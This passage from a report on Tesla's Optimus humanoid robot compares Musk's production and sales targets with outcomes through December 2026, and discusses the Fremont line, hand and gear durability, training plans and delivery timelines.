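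NEO shows that a company can offer a nearly full-sized household robot at the bottom of Musk's price range without making a million of them a year, but not that it can do so profitably. 1X has investors' money to spend and may accept a loss on each early robot in exchange for the data its operators collect in customers' homes. It will also have to pay those operators for as long as NEO needs their help with chores.

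## How many robots Tesla has built, and who can get one

Tesla has not delivered an Optimus to any outside customer or published how many it has built. Press reports of its weekly output suggest a total of perhaps 6,000 to 10,000 by early December 2026, all for Tesla's own use.

### Targets and outcomes

In July 2024 Musk promised "low production" of useful robots for Tesla's own factories in 2025, and hoped for "high production" for other companies in 2026. When he lowered expectations in January 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalled both targets in *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*.

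In January 2025, Musk said Tesla's internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 Optimus robots that year. He doubted Tesla would reach that number but was confident it would build several thousand. In March, he told employees to aim for about 5,000 in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026.

Tesla has not published a total for 2025. According to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026), the company missed the target of 10,000 robots entirely, and Musk admitted in January 2026 that no Optimus was doing "useful work" in Tesla's factories. That admission is more damaging than the lack of a total, because he had promised useful robots in 2024.

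| Date | What Musk or Tesla said | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Low production in 2025, for Tesla's own use | None doing "useful work" by January 2026 |
| July 2024 | High production in 2026, for other companies too | No outside deliveries |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots in 2025, or at least several thousand | Missed the 10,000; no published total |
| March 2025 | About 50,000 robots in 2026 | Perhaps 6,000 to 10,000 |
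| October 2025 | Fremont line to start before the end of 2026 | Met |
| January 2026 | An "agonizingly slow" start | Several hundred a week in August |
| January 2026 | Sales to the public in 2027 | Not yet due, but companies now come first |
| April 2026 | Fremont production to start in late July or August | Roughly met |
| October 2026 | First outside deliveries around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
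| October 2026 | About 20,000 robots a week, in a year or more | Not yet due |

Tesla has kept its recent dates for starting production better than its dates for volume or sales. On the October 2025 earnings call, Longport reported, Musk moved the start of the production line back to "before the end of 2026", and Tesla started it months before that deadline. But the date for sales to outside customers has slipped by one to two years, from 2026 to around the end of 2027.

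Musk warned in January 2026 that Optimus production would be "agonizingly slow" before it became "insanely fast", because almost everything in the robot is new. He said output of a new product follows an S-curve, slow at first and then steep, and that the slow stretch lasts longer the more new parts and steps there are. Tesla's cars give some idea of how long that could be. Musk wanted 5,000 Model 3s a week by December 2017, and Tesla reached that rate in the summer of 2018. Although Tesla already knew how to build cars, the Cybertruck took more than a year to get from first production to meaningful volume.

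### The Fremont line

Tesla ended production of the Model S and Model X to make room for Optimus. Techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* (2026) reported that Musk told investors about the decision in January 2026. The last cars left the factory in Fremont, California, in early May. Tesla had built more than 610,000 of the two models over 14 years, but it was selling only about 30,000 a year from a line that could make 100,000. Musk planned to replace the old line and have the new one running within four months, which he didn't think any other company had ever done.

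Tesla designed the new line to make a million robots a year, ten times as many units as the car line could make. The robots' total weight would be only about a quarter of the cars', since a Model S weighs more than two tonnes and the planned Optimus weighs 57 kg. The number of new parts is a bigger problem. Optimus has about 10,000 unique components, none of which had been mass-produced before, and Musk said output would depend on the "least lucky, slowest, dumbest part" among them.

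With so many parts, even rare shortages or defects can often stop production. Suppose each of 10,000 parts has a 99.99% chance of being available and good enough to use on a given day, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are is 0.9999 to the power 10,000, or about 37%, so at least one part would hold up the line on nearly two days in three. Tesla can reduce the stoppages by keeping spare stock, but it can't stockpile a part whose design is still changing.

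On an earlier earnings call, transcribed on AllMind, Musk predicted that Optimus would be harder to scale than any previous Tesla product, because the company could not buy the parts from existing suppliers as it does wheels and windscreens for its cars.

The million a year is a design target, and Tesla has not yet reported any installed capacity for Optimus. The table of installed annual capacity in Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists Optimus under "Construction" in both California and Texas, with a dash in place of a number. Tesla repeated both entries in its second-quarter update. The third-quarter report, published on 21 October, moved the Fremont line to "early ramp" and described its robots as the first humanoids Tesla had built to production quality, but gave no figures for output, orders or revenue. Hale (2026) pointed out in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late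 2027* that the dash was still there.

### How fast Tesla is building them

The best figures come from a September 2026 account by The Information, a technology news site, which Lambert (2026) summarised in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*. Tesla built a few dozen robots a week during small-batch testing in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted an automated line that could build more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year, and eventually about 20,000.

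Musk's price is conditional on Tesla building a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. If "several hundred" means 300 to 500 a week, Tesla's output in August was 1.5% to 2.5% of that rate and would have to increase by a factor of 40 to 67 to reach it. The managers' target of 1,000 a week is 5% of that rate.

Output had just risen about tenfold in a few months, but the early increases are probably the easiest. A factory running day and night at 400 robots a week finishes one every 25 minutes, so workers have time to correct a misaligned part by hand. At 20,000 a week, it has to finish one every 30 seconds.

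The same figures suggest that Tesla built roughly 6,000 to 10,000 robots by early December, leaving out July and anything from before April. A few dozen a week for the 13 weeks of the second quarter is about 300 to 650 robots, and August adds about 1,300 to 2,200. If Tesla then held its August rate until early December, it built another 4,000 to 7,000. The total could be too low if output kept climbing in the autumn, or too high if a parts shortage stopped the line.

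Most of these robots are for testing, training and data collection. Some work in Tesla's factories, where Tesla keeps them in tightly controlled, supervised areas and programs them for specific tasks. Tesla intends to sell a different version, which has to pass stricter durability and reliability tests. The 2026 robots are therefore much stronger evidence that Tesla can build humanoids in quantity than that it can build one customers would keep.

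### Hands, gears and wear

On the earnings call of 21 October 2026, Musk said most of the million-a-year line was installed, but that reaching 20,000 robots a week would take at least a year because parts of the design were still changing. Lambert reported that when an analyst asked which parts, an Optimus engineer named the hand and custom gears whose reliability still worried the team.

Musk agreed that the hand was the main problem. The fingers have to be soft enough to hold something delicate, yet tough enough to survive constant rubbing and gripping. Human skin has to be both too, but it can heal, unlike a robot's fingers. Musk also wanted to be sure the robot would not wear out after a month of use.

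At Musk's early unit cost of $30,000, a robot that lasted a month would cost about $1,000 a day, far more than a person's wages for the same shift. One that lasted five years would cost about $16 a day before repairs and electricity. Tesla could design the hands as replaceable parts so that they wouldn't need to last as long as the rest of the robot, but then the price of spare hands would matter to customers almost as much as the price of the robot.

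In September, The Information reported similar problems on the factory floor: fragile hands, misaligned parts and suppliers that could not maintain quality at volume. Musk and an engineer confirmed the hand and gear problems a month later, which makes the rest of the account more credible.

Gears limit both how long Tesla's robots last and how many it can make. Many robot joints use a harmonic reducer, a compact gear that turns the fast, weak spin of a small motor into slow, strong movement. 肖 (2026), in *马斯克重磅表态：特斯拉80%收入将来自机器人*, reported after the December shareholder meeting that a million robots would need about 14 million harmonic reducers, roughly six times what the world makes in a year. Even if Tesla bought that entire output, it could build only about 170,000 robots a year. Tesla plans to make its own gears, which need tolerances of a few thousandths of a millimetre, and is also designing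 the machines to make them.

Chip supply could also limit how many robots Tesla can build. Tesla plans to put its next chip, the AI5, into Optimus around April 2027. Musk told shareholders that existing suppliers could not make enough chips to scale up production of the robot. Tesla is planning its own chip plant, the Terafab, but does not expect volume production there until late 2028.

### Teaching the robots

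Tesla also has to teach the robots to use their hands. Its driving software learns from data collected by millions of customers' cars, but Optimus has no such fleet. Musk said on the October call that Tesla was still working through problems with the AI's architecture, the basic design of the software that turns what the robot senses into movement.

In *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*, Stanciuc (2026) describes Musk's solution, which is to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise in what Musk calls an Optimus Academy. The robots first watch people do a task, then try it themselves repeatedly, and Tesla uses the results to improve the software. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software team, called this "self-play" and said people learn to get around the world this way. Business Insider had reported that trainers at Fremont wore helmets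 with cameras to record tasks for the robots.

At 300 to 500 robots a week, Tesla would need between 20 weeks and more than a year to build the academy's robots. At $30,000 each, they would cost $300 million to $600 million. Tesla can afford that, but robots sent to the academy can't go to customers. Practising around the clock would also wear out the robots' hands faster, though Tesla's engineers would learn where they break.

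Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum, doubts that this kind of training can produce dexterity. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argued that companies such as Tesla were collecting the wrong data. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, which let a person feel when a glass is starting to slip or how hard a lid is resisting. A video of someone opening a jar records none of that. In his view, speech and image recognition advanced quickly only after engineers had spent decades learning how to capture sound and pictures well, and nobody has done the same for touch.

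The academy partly answers Brooks's objection. A robot that practises with its own hands can record the forces in its motors and whatever its fingertips detect, which a camera on a trainer's helmet cannot. But the robot can only learn from the sensors it has, and Tesla would have to put good touch sensors into fingers that the company is already struggling to make durable. Brooks's objection is stronger for the household jobs Musk listed in Burbank, which involve unfamiliar and breakable objects, than for factory work, where Tesla can choose a few tasks and arrange the parts to suit the robot.

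Electrek objects to the schedule. Its April article described a familiar pattern of grand vision, ambitious timelines and disappointment, and argued that starting production is very different from producing meaningful quantities. On the call that month, Musk in effect replied to such doubts by refusing to give a target for 2026. He said investors who wanted one did not understand how a production line works and that the rate was "literally impossible to predict". Electrek gave him credit for this. Refusing was better than missing another target, but it left investors with no 2026 figure to judge Tesla against.

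### The million robots in Musk's pay award

Musk has a personal reason to want Tesla to deliver a million robots, because doing so is one of the operational targets in his pay award. The award, which shareholders approved in November 2025, gives him shares in stages over ten years as Tesla meets those targets and its market value rises. On an earnings call the month before the vote, he said he was uneasy about building a "robot army" at Tesla without "strong influence" over the company, and pointed to the coming vote.

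The target is a total of one million robots, whereas the price forecast depends on a million a year. Tesla could reach the target by delivering 200,000 a year for five years and still fall short of the annual volume the forecast requires. At 500 a week, reaching the target would take about 38 years.

The award sets no condition on the robot's price. It might still help keep the price down, since Musk would have a reason to accept thinner margins if high prices were limiting deliveries. It also gives him a reason to sound optimistic, because he needs the share price to rise. That is a reason to treat his dates with caution, but it can't explain the price forecast, which he was already making in 2022.

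### Who can get one, and when

On the October call, Musk said he expected Tesla to solve the AI, design and durability problems around the end of 2027 and to start delivering robots to other companies then. The robots would do industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. He also told investors not to expect large sales in 2027. Tesla therefore has almost no chance of keeping his 2022 promise to have a robot on sale by September 2027.

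Some early December reports, based on the 3 December shareholder meeting, gave a more optimistic date for homes. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that Musk said Optimus could reach homes in roughly a year, and that a "very useful robot" made at scale should arrive around the fourth quarter of 2027. 凤凰网, covering the same meeting, reported that deliveries outside Tesla would start around the end of 2027, first for industrial work and later, as output grows, for homes.

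The two accounts can both be true only if a few homes get robots almost as soon as the first factories do. That seems unlikely while Tesla is short of robots and companies can pay more for them. The account that puts industry first also matches what Musk said in October, so it is safer to rely on. "Roughly a year" is probably best read as the earliest a first home could get a robot, not when families in general could buy one.

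Musk did not say how many robots "at scale" meant this time. If he meant a million a year, the volume he tied to the price in 2024, Tesla would have to raise production from several hundred robots a week to about 20,000 in little more than a year. In October, he thought production could not grow faster than that. The second factory, in Austin, is unlikely to help much by then, because Tesla expects to start production there only around summer 2027.

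Companies that want a humanoid robot sooner can get one from another maker. Lambert thinks the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Hyundai's subsidiary Boston Dynamics are at least as far along as Tesla, though Musk says nobody is close. Boston Dynamics planned to ship its Atlas robot to Hyundai's factories during 2026, and Agility Robotics already had Digit robots working at customers' sites, including a Toyota plant in Ontario.
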